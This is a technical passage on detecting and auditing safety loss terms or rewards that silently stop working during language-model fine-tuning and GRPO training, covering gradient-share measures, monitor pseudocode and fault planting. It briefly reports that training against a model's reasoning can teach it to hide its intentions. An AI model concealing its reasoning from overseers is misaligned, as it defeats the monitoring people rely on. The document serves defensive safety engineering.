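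In supervised fine-tuning, the mask that keeps the prompt out of the loss can also exclude the response. Code often finds the start of the response by searching for a marker. If the refusal examples use a slightly different format, the search can fail and the mask can cover the whole example. Cutting examples to a maximum length can have the same effect when a long harmful prompt fills the available length. If the loss is an average over unmasked tokens, these examples drop out of it. Verma devotes a chapter to a masking bug that silently ruins supervised fine-tuning.

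A safety reward becomes constant if its classifier fails and the code substitutes a default score, such as 1 for "safe", whenever a request times out or the answer is unreadable. Under GRPO, every group then behaves like the uniform groups described earlier, and turning off the division by the standard deviation doesn't restore the safety reward's effect. A constant score of 1 looks like perfect safety on a dashboard. For a reward stuck at zero, Verma first checks the variance within each group and the code that extracts the answer.

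GRPO's loss curve doesn't show whether the reward is working. When the code makes one update per batch, the advantages in each group cancel, so the reward part of the reported loss is zero even if the reward works. In the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*, someone replying to a user calculated that the reported loss of about 0.000022 was only the KL of 0.00055 times its weight of 0.04. The gradient norm was between 0.06 and 0.12 throughout, so the model was learning.

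Rounding can erase a correctly computed update. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in training, stores only two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.00012 apart. With a learning rate of one in a million, Adam typically changes a weight by about 0.000001 per step, which rounds back to the old value. If the code stores the weights only in this format, most of them may never change. This affects the task and safety terms alike, so a developer would probably notice that nothing improves. But if the code adds up gradients in bfloat16, rounding can erase only the safety term's contribution. For example, a task gradient of 1 plus a safety gradient of 0.003 rounds to 1, so the optimizer never receives the safety part. Keeping the weights and the gradient sums in 32-bit precision avoids both problems.

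| Fault | Symptom | Simplest test |
|---|---|---|
| Detached term | The term's value changes only as a side effect of training on the other objectives | Ask for the gradient of the safety term alone, which should produce an error or nothing at all |
| Wrong mask | The number of visible tokens from safety examples is zero or far too low | Print the visible tokens of ten safety examples and check that they are the refusals |
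| Constant reward | The safety score has no spread across the whole run, even on prompts that draw mixed responses | Score one clearly safe and one clearly harmful response by hand and check that the scores differ |
| Rounded-away update | The safety gradient is nonzero, but the stored sum or the weights are identical with and without it | Apply one update from the safety term alone in 16-bit and in 32-bit precision, and count how many weights change in each |

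## Measuring how much each term contributes to an update

The tests for coding errors show whether a safety term can change the model. If it can, a developer also needs to know how much of each update comes from the term, and whether the update as a whole helps or hurts the term's goal. The common measures can give very different results for the same update.

### Four measures of one update

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of term $i$, $w_i$ its weight and $g = \sum_i w_i g_i$ the combined gradient.

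| Measure | Formula | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient norm, often as a share of the summed norms | $\lVert w_i g_i\rVert$ | A flat, detached or very small term | Cancellation by other terms |
| Cosine with the combined gradient | $\langle g_i, g\rangle / (\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert)$ | An update that works against the term | The size of the term |
| Signed share | $w_i\langle g_i, g\rangle / \lVert g\rVert^2$ | A term that makes no net progress | Whether it is idle or stalled |
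| Change in the term's own loss | $L_i(\theta_{t+1}) - L_i(\theta_t)$ | Harm from other terms, the optimizer or curvature | What would have happened without the term |

The signed shares add up to one, because $\sum_i w_i\langle g_i, g\rangle = \langle g, g\rangle$. In plain gradient descent with a small step, term $i$'s loss changes by $-\eta\langle g_i, g\rangle$ and the combined loss by $-\eta\|g\|^2$. Term $i$'s signed share is therefore the fraction of the drop in the combined loss that comes from its weighted loss.

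In the stalled example from earlier, $g_{\text{task}} = (3, -2)$, $g_{\text{safe}} = (0, 2)$ and both weights are 1. The gradient norms are 3.61 and 2, so the safety term accounts for 36% of their sum and appears active. But its cosine with the combined gradient, (3, 0), is zero, as are its signed share and the change in its loss, so it appears inactive by those three measures. Even so, removing it would make the safety loss rise by $4\eta$ per step.

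The table compares this case with four others. The safety weight is 0.5 in the fourth row and 1 elsewhere.

| Safety term | Weighted gradients (task, safety) | Share of summed norms | Cosine | Signed share | Change in safety loss | Change without the term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | (3, 0), (0, 4) | 57% | 0.80 | 64% | −16$\eta$ | 0 |
| Idle | (3, 4), (0, 0) | 0% | Undefined | 0% | 0 | 0 |
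| Stalled | (3, −2), (0, 2) | 36% | 0 | 0% | 0 | +4$\eta$ |
| Losing ground | (3, −2), (0, 1) | 22% | −0.32 | −10% | +2$\eta$ | +4$\eta$ |
| Crowded out | (10, 0), (0, 0.5) | 5% | 0.05 | 0.25% | −0.25$\eta$ | 0 |

A threshold chosen for one measure doesn't apply to another. In the last row, the safety term has 5% of the summed norms but a signed share of only 0.25%, because the gradients are at right angles, so the signed share compares their squared lengths.

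Signed shares also become meaningless when the combined gradient is close to zero. If the weighted task and safety gradients are (3, −2) and (−2.9, 2), their shares are 3,000% and −2,900%. Logging the numerator and denominator separately and dividing later is safer.

None of these measures can distinguish a satisfied term from a dormant one, and the gradient measures can't expose a penalty like the L2 example.

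### Which term moved which loss

A fuller record splits the change in every loss by the term that caused it:

$$\Delta L_i \approx -\eta\sum_j w_j\,\langle g_i, g_j\rangle$$

For the stalled example, this gives a small table.

| | Caused by the task term | Caused by the safety term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in task loss | −13$\eta$ | +4$\eta$ | −9$\eta$ |
| Change in safety loss | +4$\eta$ | −4$\eta$ | 0 |

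An idle term has a column of zeros, while a stalled term has a nonzero column but a row that adds up to zero. The table separates these two states, which look the same in the signed share, and can be computed from only the inner products between the terms' gradients.

Papers give the formula more often than they report the measurement. *TME-ContextNet* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula for an extra training target in a model that identifies cells in tissue images, but it compares the targets by final performance and doesn't measure how well their gradients align.

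### Splitting a policy gradient by reward

In reinforcement learning the rewards usually enter the update as a sum, so there is no separate safety loss to differentiate. The gradient still splits cleanly, because it is linear in the advantage. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, prove this for REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. GRPO's advantage, as shown earlier, is a sum of one part per reward, all with the same divisor. If $a_{kj}$ is reward $k$'s part for response $j$, then $A_j = \sum_k a_{kj}$, and the update direction for a group of $G$ responses is

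$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_j A_j\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x) \;=\; \sum_k\Big[\frac{1}{G}\sum_j a_{kj}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)\Big]$$

The bracket is reward $k$'s own gradient, which the code can compute with one backward pass that uses $a_{kj}$ in place of $A_j$. (A backward pass is the calculation that produces a gradient.)

The divisor has to be the one that training used. Running GRPO separately on each reward would divide each by its own standard deviation and ignore the covariances between rewards. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026) attributes the gap between the separate and combined objectives to those covariances. It argues that the gap is usually small for format and accuracy rewards, which have little covariance. The gap can be large for safety and helpfulness because they often conflict.

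A second complication is ratio clipping, which most GRPO code uses to limit how far one batch can move the model. A token's gradient becomes zero if its ratio of current to original probability (the same ratio as in the TRL example) has already moved too far in the direction the advantage favors. Whether that happens depends on the sign of the total advantage, so the gradient is no longer linear in the advantage.

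Suppose a token's ratio is 1.3, the limit is 1.2, and the response has a total advantage of +1.31, of which safety contributes −0.30. The token adds no gradient in training because its ratio is above the limit and the total advantage is positive. If a monitor passes only the safety part through the same loss function, the advantage is negative, so the limit doesn't apply and the monitor reports a safety gradient that training never used.

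The split is exact again if we use the total advantage to decide which tokens training ignores, then apply that same mask to every reward's part. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) writes post-training gradients as a product in which the mask and the advantage are separate factors, which makes this easy to see. Lu and colleagues instead set the clipping limit so high that it practically never applied, and left the KL penalty out of the rewards. If the code makes only one update per batch, every ratio starts at 1 and no token reaches the limit.

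### The covariance share

A much cheaper measure uses only the scores. Let $R_i$ be reward $i$ including its weight, and $R$ the total. The covariance share is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R_i, R)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

Like signed shares, covariance shares add up to one, because the variance of a sum equals the sum of all the covariances between its parts. If the gradients $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x)$ of the responses in a group all had the same length and were orthogonal to one another, the covariance share would equal the signed share. In practice, the two are only approximately equal because responses to the same prompt have words in common.

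The calculation is short for the four responses with helpfulness scores of 9, 5, 5 and 1 and safety scores of 0, 1, 1 and 1.

| Response | Total minus mean | Safety minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.25 | −0.75 | −2.4375 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 4 | −3.75 | 0.25 | −0.9375 |

The products average −0.8125 and the variance of the total is 6.1875, so safety's share is about −13% and helpfulness's is 113%. Like the negative correlation found earlier, the negative share means the update favors less safe responses.

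The shares can also show when one reward dominates the others because of its scale. Hu and colleagues give an example with three rewards in which the third has a variance of 14.17, compared with 15.55 for the total. Its covariance share is 93%, which leaves about 3% for each of the other two. If the safety reward were one of those two, the chart would show the imbalance before the first update.

Several details affect whether the figure is trustworthy:

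- The covariance has to come from within each group. If half the prompts draw only safe responses and half draw only unsafe ones, the safety score has a standard deviation of 0.5 over the batch but zero in every group, so it contributes nothing. Von Csefalvay publishes monitoring code that warns when one reward's logged standard deviation falls below 0.01. That check would miss this case if the logged figure covers the whole batch.
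- Groups without any spread in the total have no share, and the code should count them separately.
- Under separate normalization, as in GDPO, two equally weighted rewards each get a share of exactly 50% in any group where both vary (unless they cancel completely), however strongly they conflict. The correlation between the reward and the advantage is more informative there. By a second formula in *MO-GRPO*, the correlation for safety in the four-response example is +0.30, compared with −0.75 under ordinary GRPO.

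Covariance shares also don't measure gradient size, which matters when prompts of different kinds share a batch. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained three models with GRPO on mixtures of tasks, sampling each task equally often. Larger advantages went with larger gradients within a task, but not across tasks. For Qwen2.5-7B, squared gradient norms on basic arithmetic were up to 33 times those on harder mathematics, and those on coding were up to 15 times those on a standard mathematics set. If safety prompts produce small gradients, the safety reward can have a large covariance share on its own prompts and still have little influence on the batch's update.

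### What the optimizer does to the shares

All the gradient measures so far describe the gradient, but the model moves by whatever step the optimizer makes of it. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, $m$ of its gradient and $v$ of its squared gradient. Apart from a small correction early in training, its step is

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Adam's average $m$ is linear in past gradients, so a monitor can keep a separate $m^{(i)}$ for each term. The divisor depends on the combined gradient but is the same for every term, so the step splits exactly into parts $-\eta\, m^{(i)}/(\sqrt v+\epsilon)$, apart from any weight decay. These parts don't show what step Adam would have taken without a given term, because removing the term would also change $v$.

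The crowded-out example shows how much Adam's divisor matters. In plain gradient descent, the fall in the safety loss was 0.25% of the fall in the combined loss. If both gradients stay constant, Adam moves both parameters equally far, and this share rises to 4.8%. If the task gradient also fluctuates from batch to batch along the second parameter, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5, $v$ increases for that parameter. The average step along it shrinks to a tenth of its previous size, and the share falls to 0.5%. The task gradient's fluctuations therefore slow the safety term's progress even though they average to zero.

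Momentum, the averaging in $m$, makes a safety term's contribution fade gradually even when its gradient suddenly vanishes. With the usual setting of 0.9, its contribution to $m$ falls to 10% of its former size after 22 steps and 1% after 44.

Clipping the norm of the combined gradient multiplies every term by the same factor, so it doesn't change each term's share of the current gradient. If that factor is constant across batches, it also largely cancels in Adam, because it scales $m$ and $\sqrt v$ equally. It doesn't cancel if it varies, because when a batch has a very large task gradient, clipping also shrinks its safety gradient, and the batch counts for less in $m$.

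The most direct way to include all these effects is to measure the safety loss on a fixed batch just before and just after the update. This takes two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model) and no gradients, but it doesn't show which term caused the change.

### Averaging out batch noise

A gradient from one batch is an estimate. Its squared norm is too large on average, because it includes the noise:

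$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g_i\|^2 = \|g_i\|^2 + \text{variance of the noise}$$

A term whose gradient is pure noise can therefore appear active at every step, as the KL penalty with a zero-mean gradient does. Taking the inner product of gradients from two independent batches solves this. Their noise is uncorrelated, so the product averages to the squared norm of the expected gradient. In the earlier example with batches of four responses, the faulty penalty's squared gradient averages 0.0625, but the product over two batches averages zero. For the correct penalty, the product averages 0.30.

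The same method works for inner products between different terms. A developer should average the products over several checks before dividing, because a ratio of noisy numbers can vary widely. Even then, the sign of a small inner product is easier to determine than its size.

Measuring each reward's contribution separately also removes noise that remains in the actual update. *Critical-State RL* (2026) analyzes a similar problem in conversations where a model makes several independent decisions that all share one advantage. Each decision's gradient is correct on average, but with $K$ decisions of equal reward variance, the shared advantage has $K$ times the variance of one decision's reward. Helpfulness scores can likewise add noise to the update from a summed reward. A monitor that isolates the safety contribution may then find a clear direction that the model follows only on average over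 many updates.

### Methods for attributing progress

Researchers have built several methods on these inner products, mostly to choose weights or explain predictions. They differ in what they compare.

Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, ask when an auxiliary loss helps a main one. At each step, they compute the cosine between the two losses' gradients and use the auxiliary gradient only if the cosine isn't negative. They prove that the main loss still converges if the steps are small enough, though possibly more slowly. In an image-classification test with unrelated classes, the method didn't stop the auxiliary task from doing harm until about step 15,000. They suggest noise in the cosine as one reason for the delay, and caution that the cosine describes only the current step.

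If safety were the auxiliary loss, their rule would make the safety term dormant. The cosine in the stalled example is −0.55, so the code would drop the safety gradient and the safety loss would rise by $4\eta$. If safety were the main loss, the code would drop the task gradient instead.

GradNorm, a 2018 method for training one network on several tasks, measures the norm of each task's weighted gradient at a shared layer and adjusts the weights until the norms match their targets. A task whose loss has fallen more slowly than the others gets a higher target. In the stalled example, GradNorm without that adjustment for speed would set the weights to about 1.29 for safety and 0.71 for the task, and the safety loss would start to fall. It wouldn't detect the conflict, though, and it would have lowered the safety weight if the safety gradient had been larger than the task gradient.

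Loss Change Allocation follows the step instead of the gradient. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, multiply each parameter's gradient by the distance the parameter actually moved:

$$L(\theta_{t+1})-L(\theta_t) \;\approx\; \sum_p \frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_p}\,\big(\theta_{p,t+1}-\theta_{p,t}\big)$$

Each product measures how much parameter $p$ raised or lowered the loss. The products can be summed over layers or time. *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) notes that they apply to any optimizer because they use the parameters' actual movement. Lan and colleagues trained small image classifiers with Adam or gradient descent (usually with momentum) and found that only 50% to 58% of the parameters lowered the loss in a typical step. In one network, the first and last layers raised the loss over the whole run.

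To apply the method to safety, a developer would use the gradient of the safety loss alone. *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (2019) does something similar, splitting the change in loss by parameter to study how training on a sequence of tasks reduces performance on earlier ones.

Lan and colleagues also correct for curvature by replacing the gradient at the start of the step with a weighted average of the gradients at the start, middle and end, in proportions of 1, 4 and 1. The correction matters for a satisfied safety term because its gradient can be zero at the start of the step. Suppose the safety loss is $10\theta^2$ and the task moves $\theta$ from 0 to 0.1, which raises the loss by 0.1. Using only the starting gradient, which is zero, would give no change. The gradients at the middle and end are 1 and 2, so the weighted average is 1, and multiplying it by the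 step of 0.1 gives the exact rise. Lan and colleagues compute gradients over the entire training set, which takes a lot of compute. A fixed set of safety prompts would take much less.

TracIn attributes a change in loss to training examples. Whenever training uses example $z'$, the method adds $\eta\,\langle\nabla L(z),\nabla L(z')\rangle$ to that example's score for a test example $z$. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls training examples that lower the test loss its proponents. The attribution is simple if each step uses one example. With a batch, it relies on the update in plain gradient descent being a sum of the examples' gradients. Grouping the gradients by term instead of by example gives the two-by-two table above, summed over the run. In practice, TracIn uses a few saved checkpoints, so it can miss a short period in which a term was inactive.

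Influence functions answer a different question, namely how the finished model would change if training had given a term slightly more weight. At a minimum of the combined loss, with $H$ the matrix of its second derivatives, the effect on the safety loss is

$$\frac{dL_{\text{safe}}}{dw_j} = -\,g_{\text{safe}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_j$$

This formula accounts for how the other terms would respond, which no single-step measure does. But inverting $H$ for a large model requires approximations, and the formula assumes that training has converged on fixed data. Reinforcement learning violates that assumption because the model keeps writing new responses. A dormant term also scores zero because its gradient is zero.

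### Attribution to separate rewards in language models

The closest published work on language models uses such measures to adjust the reward weights. Lu and colleagues calculate an influence score for each reward,

$$I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\; \sum_k \nabla J_k\Big\rangle$$

where $J_i$ is the expected value of reward $i$. This is the numerator of the signed share with all weights set to 1. At each step, the code multiplies each weight by an exponential of the score and rescales the weights to add up to one.

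Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The weight on conciseness, which the model learned quickly, fell from a third to about a fifth, while the weight on accuracy kept growing. Averaged over the best trade-offs in each GRPO run, the changing weights gave 83.6% accuracy with 650 tokens per answer, while fixed equal weights gave 83.0% with 861 tokens. They also report better trade-offs than with fixed weights when rewarding accurate database code and resistance to injection attacks.

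The rule is risky when a safety reward conflicts with the others. In the stalled example, the influence scores are 9 for the task and 0 for safety. If the exponent is a tenth of the score, one adjustment changes equal weights to 0.71 for the task and 0.29 for safety. The safety loss was flat before the adjustment, but now rises by $1.7\eta$ per step. The score works as a diagnostic, but using it to adjust the weights can make a stalled term get worse.

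Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, start from a different observation, that a reward close to its maximum can keep a large influence as long as it still varies within groups. They measure saturation by where the batch's mean reward lies within its possible range:

$$s_k = \frac{\bar r_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max}-r_k^{\min}}$$

The method normalizes each reward separately, then multiplies that reward's weight by $(1-s_k)^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment. It scored higher than GDPO on correctness in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks.

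Plotting $1-s_k$, the remaining headroom, beside the covariance share helps to interpret a low share. A safety reward with a low share is probably satisfied on the training prompts if little headroom remains, but may be dormant if the headroom is large. Wang and colleagues caution that the model may be unable to reach some of the remaining range.

Using headroom to set the weights is less attractive for safety. If the four responses make up the whole batch and helpfulness ranges from 0 to 10, saturation is 0.75 for safety and 0.5 for helpfulness. With $\gamma = 1$, the unsafe response's advantage before the final batch normalization rises from −0.32 to +0.27, the highest of the four. Under the formula that Wang and colleagues derive for such reversals, any $\gamma$ above 0.29 makes training favor the unsafe response.

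### A large gradient does not mean progress

Wu and colleagues also found that the model did not learn more on tasks with larger gradients. In one mixture, coding had the largest gradients but one of the smallest gains in reward, and arithmetic kept its large gradients after it had almost stopped improving. When they sampled large-gradient tasks more often, average accuracy fell in five of six comparisons.

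They found no explanation in rewards, advantages or text length, and concluded that the differences are inherent to the tasks. Some of the difference may also be noise, since squared batch norms include noise. Either way, a safety term can have a large norm while producing little progress, so a monitor should plot the change in the safety loss or score next to the norm.

A small gradient can also have a large effect. In *Chain-of-Look Spatial Reasoning for Dense Surgical Instrument Counting*, Bhyri, Quaranto and colleagues (2026) trained an image model with a classification loss, a location loss and a "neighboring" loss for the spacing between instruments. They report that with equal weights, the gradients of the location and neighboring losses were 1,000 to 4,000 times weaker than the classification gradient and made up 0.09% of the total. After reweighting, their share rose to 0.56% and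 the average counting error fell from 3.23 instruments to 0.88.

The neighboring loss by itself supplied only about 0.4% of the summed norms in the final model, but when Bhyri and colleagues trained without it, the error doubled to 1.81. An alarm set at 1% would have flagged a useful loss. The loss may have mattered despite its small share because they used Adam, which can turn a small but consistent gradient into a sizable step.

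The case is weaker evidence about the choice of weights. The paper's table lists the same weights (1, 10 and 100) for two runs with very different errors, 2.35 and 0.88, so either at least one entry is wrong or the runs differed in some other way.

### Alarms in working software

Two scientific packages have code that a developer could adapt. One, homodyne, fits physical models to measured data. It raises an alarm if the gradient norm for one group of parameters stays below 1% of the norm for another group in five consecutive checks. It can then log a warning, reset some parameters, change the optimization method or stop. The alarm rearms if the ratio recovers. After a short initial grace period, a separate test can also check for individual parameters with gradients below $10^{-8}$. The software compares groups of parameters, but the same logic applies to loss terms.

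Requiring several low readings in a row prevents most false alarms, but it also delays detection. If a healthy term fell below the threshold in 20% of checks by chance, independently each time, five given checks would all be low only 0.03% of the time.

*Source code for sage.architecture.custom_losses.gradient_balancer* computes each loss's gradient norm every 250 steps, after a 500-step warm-up, and uses the norms to set the loss weights. It discards infinite or undefined readings and smooths the rest with a running average that keeps 70% of its old value at each check. If a norm suddenly drops to zero, its average takes 13 checks, or 3,250 steps, to fall below 1% of its former value. An alarm should therefore use a shorter average than a weighting rule does.

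According to comments in the same code, measuring gradients through a compiled model (one that PyTorch has optimized for speed) is unreliable and can produce false zeros, so the code measures them on the uncompiled version. For production runs, the developers recommend fixed weights from an earlier measurement, so these runs have no live monitor.

### A monitor in pseudocode

This monitor combines the inner products with the change in the safety loss. The index `s` marks the safety term.

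```text
at every N-th step after warm-up:
    split the batch by prompt into two halves, a and b
    for each term i:
        ga[i] = w[i] * gradient of loss i on half a
        gb[i] = w[i] * gradient of loss i on half b
    for each pair of terms i, j:
        M[i][j] = average over the last 5 checks of
                  (ga[i]·gb[j] + gb[i]·ga[j]) / 2
    total = sum of all entries of M

    before = safety loss on a fixed probe batch
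    take the ordinary training step
    after  = safety loss on the same probe batch
    change = average of (after - before) over the last 5 checks

    if total is too small compared with its noise:
        report "shares undefined"
    else:
        signed_share[i] = (sum of row i of M) / total
        removal = sqrt(max(M[s][s], 0) / total)
        if removal < 0.01:   report "safety term idle"
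        else if change >= 0: report "stalled or losing ground"
```

`removal` is the length of the weighted safety gradient divided by the length of the combined gradient, the same ratio used to define an idle term. It is 67% in the stalled example.

For a GRPO reward, the loss for reward $k$ uses that reward's part of the advantage and the mask from the total. Here `r[k][j]` is the score that reward $k$ gives response $j$:

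```text
part[k][j] = w[k] * (r[k][j] - group mean of r[k]) / (std of total + eps)
keep       = tokens that training does not clip, given the total advantage
loss[k]    = -average over tokens of (keep * ratio * part[k])
```

The probe batch can then be a stored set of responses with fixed safety advantages. It goes out of date as the model changes, so the code has to renew it from time to time.

A 1% threshold on length corresponds to 0.01% on the squared lengths in `M`, which may be below the noise. The spread of `M[s][s]` between checks shows whether the monitor can detect so small a value. If it can't, the developer needs more prompts per check or a higher threshold. Any threshold, like the early-warning rule for collapsing game agents, should first be tested on runs whose outcome the developer already knows.

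### What monitoring costs

If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, a backward pass takes roughly two, so an ordinary training step takes about three. Measuring $K$ terms on the same batch adds one forward pass and $K$ backward passes, or about $1+2K$ units. With three terms, each check takes about as much computation as 2.3 training steps, plus two forward passes on the probe batch.

| Check every | Extra computation | Steps covered by five checks |
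|---|---|---|
| Step | 233% | 5 |
| 10 steps | 23% | 50 |
| 50 steps | 4.7% | 250 |
| 250 steps | 0.9% | 1,250 |

In reinforcement learning, the monitor adds a smaller fraction to the training time, because generating the responses often takes much of that time and the monitor reuses them. Computing the covariance share takes almost no time, so the code can log it at every step.

Memory can be the tighter limit. One gradient for a model with 8 billion parameters takes 16 GB in 16-bit precision, and the pseudocode keeps six gradients in memory for three terms. Measuring gradients for only a tenth of the parameters reduces the total from 96 GB to under 10 GB.

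Measuring only some layers also saves computation. The amount saved depends on where the layers are, because the backward pass must run from the output back to the earliest measured layer. In a 32-layer model, measuring only the last eight layers takes about a quarter of the computation of a full backward pass, while measuring eight layers in the middle takes about 44%. Lu and colleagues used only middle layers, on the grounds that these tend to hold the most general knowledge.

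Safety gradients can conflict with task gradients in some attention heads and agree with them in others, so a monitor that saves compute by always sampling the same layers could miss a conflict elsewhere for the whole run. Sampling different layers at each check and occasionally measuring the full model reduces this risk with little extra compute.

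## Auditing a training run for a dormant safety term

An audit starts with a written target for each safety term, such as "the model refuses requests for help with fraud, including in role-play, at least 98% of the time". Without this target, an auditor can tell that a term is idle, but not whether it is satisfied or dormant.

### Before training

The easiest check is to compare the number of examples used from each dataset with the plan, which would have exposed the dataset missing from Claude Opus 4's training. The code should also count the tokens that the loss mask keeps. Counts don't reveal errors inside an example, so *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for validating training runs at Amazon, compares every example token by token with a version built from the model's official template. In one model's training setup, Wen and colleagues found that the mask left out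 the token that ends a reply, so the model never learned when to stop, even though its loss fell as usual.

Next, the auditor tests the safety term on known violations. Fifty harmful prompts, each with a safe and a harmful response written by hand, are enough to start. The safety classifier should score the two responses differently. The gradient of the safety term alone, averaged over many batches with the parameters fixed, should be clearly nonzero. A small update using only this gradient should make the safe responses more likely relative to the harmful ones. This last check catches a penalty with the wrong sign, which has a large, steady gradient but trains the model to do harm.

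Anthropic disclosed that in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, the reward code had access to the model's reasoning. Such access can teach a model to hide its intentions in its reasoning. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a critique by the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests editing only the reasoning in random episodes and checking whether the reward changes. An auditor can adapt this test to look for a dormant safety term by replacing a harmful response with a refusal and checking that the safety reward changes.

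Redwood Research also suggests reading 100 random inputs exactly as the reward function received them. If 8% of inputs have a fault, reading 100 will miss it only about 0.02% of the time. But an earlier error of the same kind affected under 0.01% of the samples, and reading 100 inputs would catch a fault that rare at most 1% of the time.

The last check before training is to set the term's weight to zero and recompute the update on the same batches. Setting the weight to zero is a better test than doubling it, because under GRPO a nonzero weight can cancel out even when the safety reward determines the whole update.

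Computing the same update twice shows how much variation is noise. Wen and colleagues use a similar rule to compare gradients with those from a trusted version, and raise an alarm when the difference exceeds four times the noise. The difference was at most 3.44 times the noise in steps without known defects, and at least 4.35 times in faulty steps that failed the check. Because this gap is narrow, an auditor should measure the noise in each new setup.

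The comparison should include the stored weights as well as the gradients. In one configuration that stored weights in 16-bit precision, Wen and colleagues found that 92% of the sampled weights that should have changed in a step did not, while the loss looked normal.

Software can automate some of these checks. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) presents a library that runs 18 checks on a single batch, including whether every parameter receives a gradient. On 191 models of unfamiliar architectures, it detected 78% of the planted bugs, compared with 48% for a tool that monitors training. The checks take about a second, but of 28 silent bugs that programmers had reported on Stack Overflow, only 3 were of a kind that such a library could detect before training. An auditor has to run the library on the safety term alone, because a check of the combined loss would miss a detached safety term.

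### Planting faults to test the alarms

If no alarm goes off during a run, either the run is healthy or the alarms don't work. Auditors can tell which by deliberately planting a fault and checking whether an alarm goes off.

Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, planted faults in four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum. In each task, the environment sent observations and rewards to a separate program that trained the model. Some faults replaced observations, actions or rewards with zeros, with the previous step's values or with values from another copy of the environment. Others rounded numbers, skipped steps or misreported the end of an episode. Each fault affected a single value, a small percentage of values or all of them.

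Gou and Lu compared several ways to detect these faults:

- A learning-curve threshold flagged runs whose score improved too little.
- A seed comparison flagged final scores more than three standard deviations from those of ten healthy runs.
- A weight comparison tested whether the final weights matched a healthy run with the same seed, bit for bit.
- An episode record, kept at the environment, counted episodes and added up their rewards for comparison with the trainer's log.
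- A step ledger recorded what each side sent and received, then compared the two records step by step.

The table shows how many of three runs each check caught on the pendulum task.

| Fault | Learning curve | Seed comparison | Weight comparison | Episode record | Step ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of observations set to zero | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1% of rewards set to zero | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
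| Every reward one step late | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Every reward set to zero | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| First reward of each episode missing from the log | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Across all four tasks, the learning-curve threshold caught at most 10% of faulty runs unless the fault affected every value. The seed comparison caught at most 21%. The step ledger caught all 585 faulty runs in which Gou and Lu used it and raised no false alarms. On the pendulum task, it added a median of 3% to training time.

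Learning curves missed the faults partly because healthy runs vary so much. In a simulated running task, one wrong value changed the final score by a median of 85 points, but scores from different seeds had a standard deviation of 146. Most of the faults also did little harm. Of the 728 faulty runs that passed both curve checks, 723 produced a model that scored no more than three standard deviations below healthy ones. The curves therefore mostly reflected the model's performance accurately, but they did not show that training had departed from its design. A fault in a safety term may be even harder to detect, because it need not lower the task score at all.

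A missing penalty can look like success in a training log. In the pendulum task, rewards are never positive, so zero is the best possible score. When Gou and Lu set every reward to zero, the log showed a perfect score, but the trained models actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639. The learning-curve check caught this only because the logged score never improved. If a safety penalty stopped working, the log would likewise show no violations.

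For a safety reward, a developer can keep a similar ledger between the classifier and the training code. One side records each text the classifier received and the score it returned, and the other records each text the training code sent and the score it used. If the classifier timed out and the training code substituted a default score, only the training code's side would contain a score. The ledger can't detect a classifier that scores harmful text as safe, because both sides would agree.

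An auditor can plant faults in a copy of the run and check that the right alarm goes off.

| Planted fault | What should detect it |
|---|---|
| Leave out the refusal examples | The count of examples used |
| Return a score of 1 for every response | The scores of the hand-written pairs |
| Cut the safety weight to 15% of its value | The term's share of the update |
| Detach the safety term after 500 steps | The term's gradient, measured alone |
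| Swap the safety scores of two responses | The ledger |

The third fault copies one from *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026), which cut the reward for a large treasure in a grid game from 10 to 1.5. This made staying near the small treasures a reasonable strategy for the agent, although the code had no bug.

Subtle faults test a detector more informatively than obvious ones. In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted 16 types of fault in language-model reinforcement learning. Some grew gradually, came and went, or started late. Their detector's F1 score, which combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that were real, fell from 88% on obvious faults to 74% on subtle ones. For identifying the type of fault, it fell from 86% to 42%. These figures reveal little about false alarms, since only 11 of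 the 779 runs were healthy. None of the fault types was the loss of one reward among several, so the results don't show how well the detector would find a dormant safety term.

An alarm that catches ten out of ten planted faults could still have a true miss rate as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Catching thirty out of thirty would lower that limit to about 10%.

### During training

At each check, the monitor logs the safety term's share of the update, the change in safety loss on a fixed batch, and any multiplier. For a safety reward, it also logs the raw scores and the shares of all-safe, all-unsafe and mixed groups. An audit needs all these readings broken down by prompt type, and the gradients and losses also broken down by token position.

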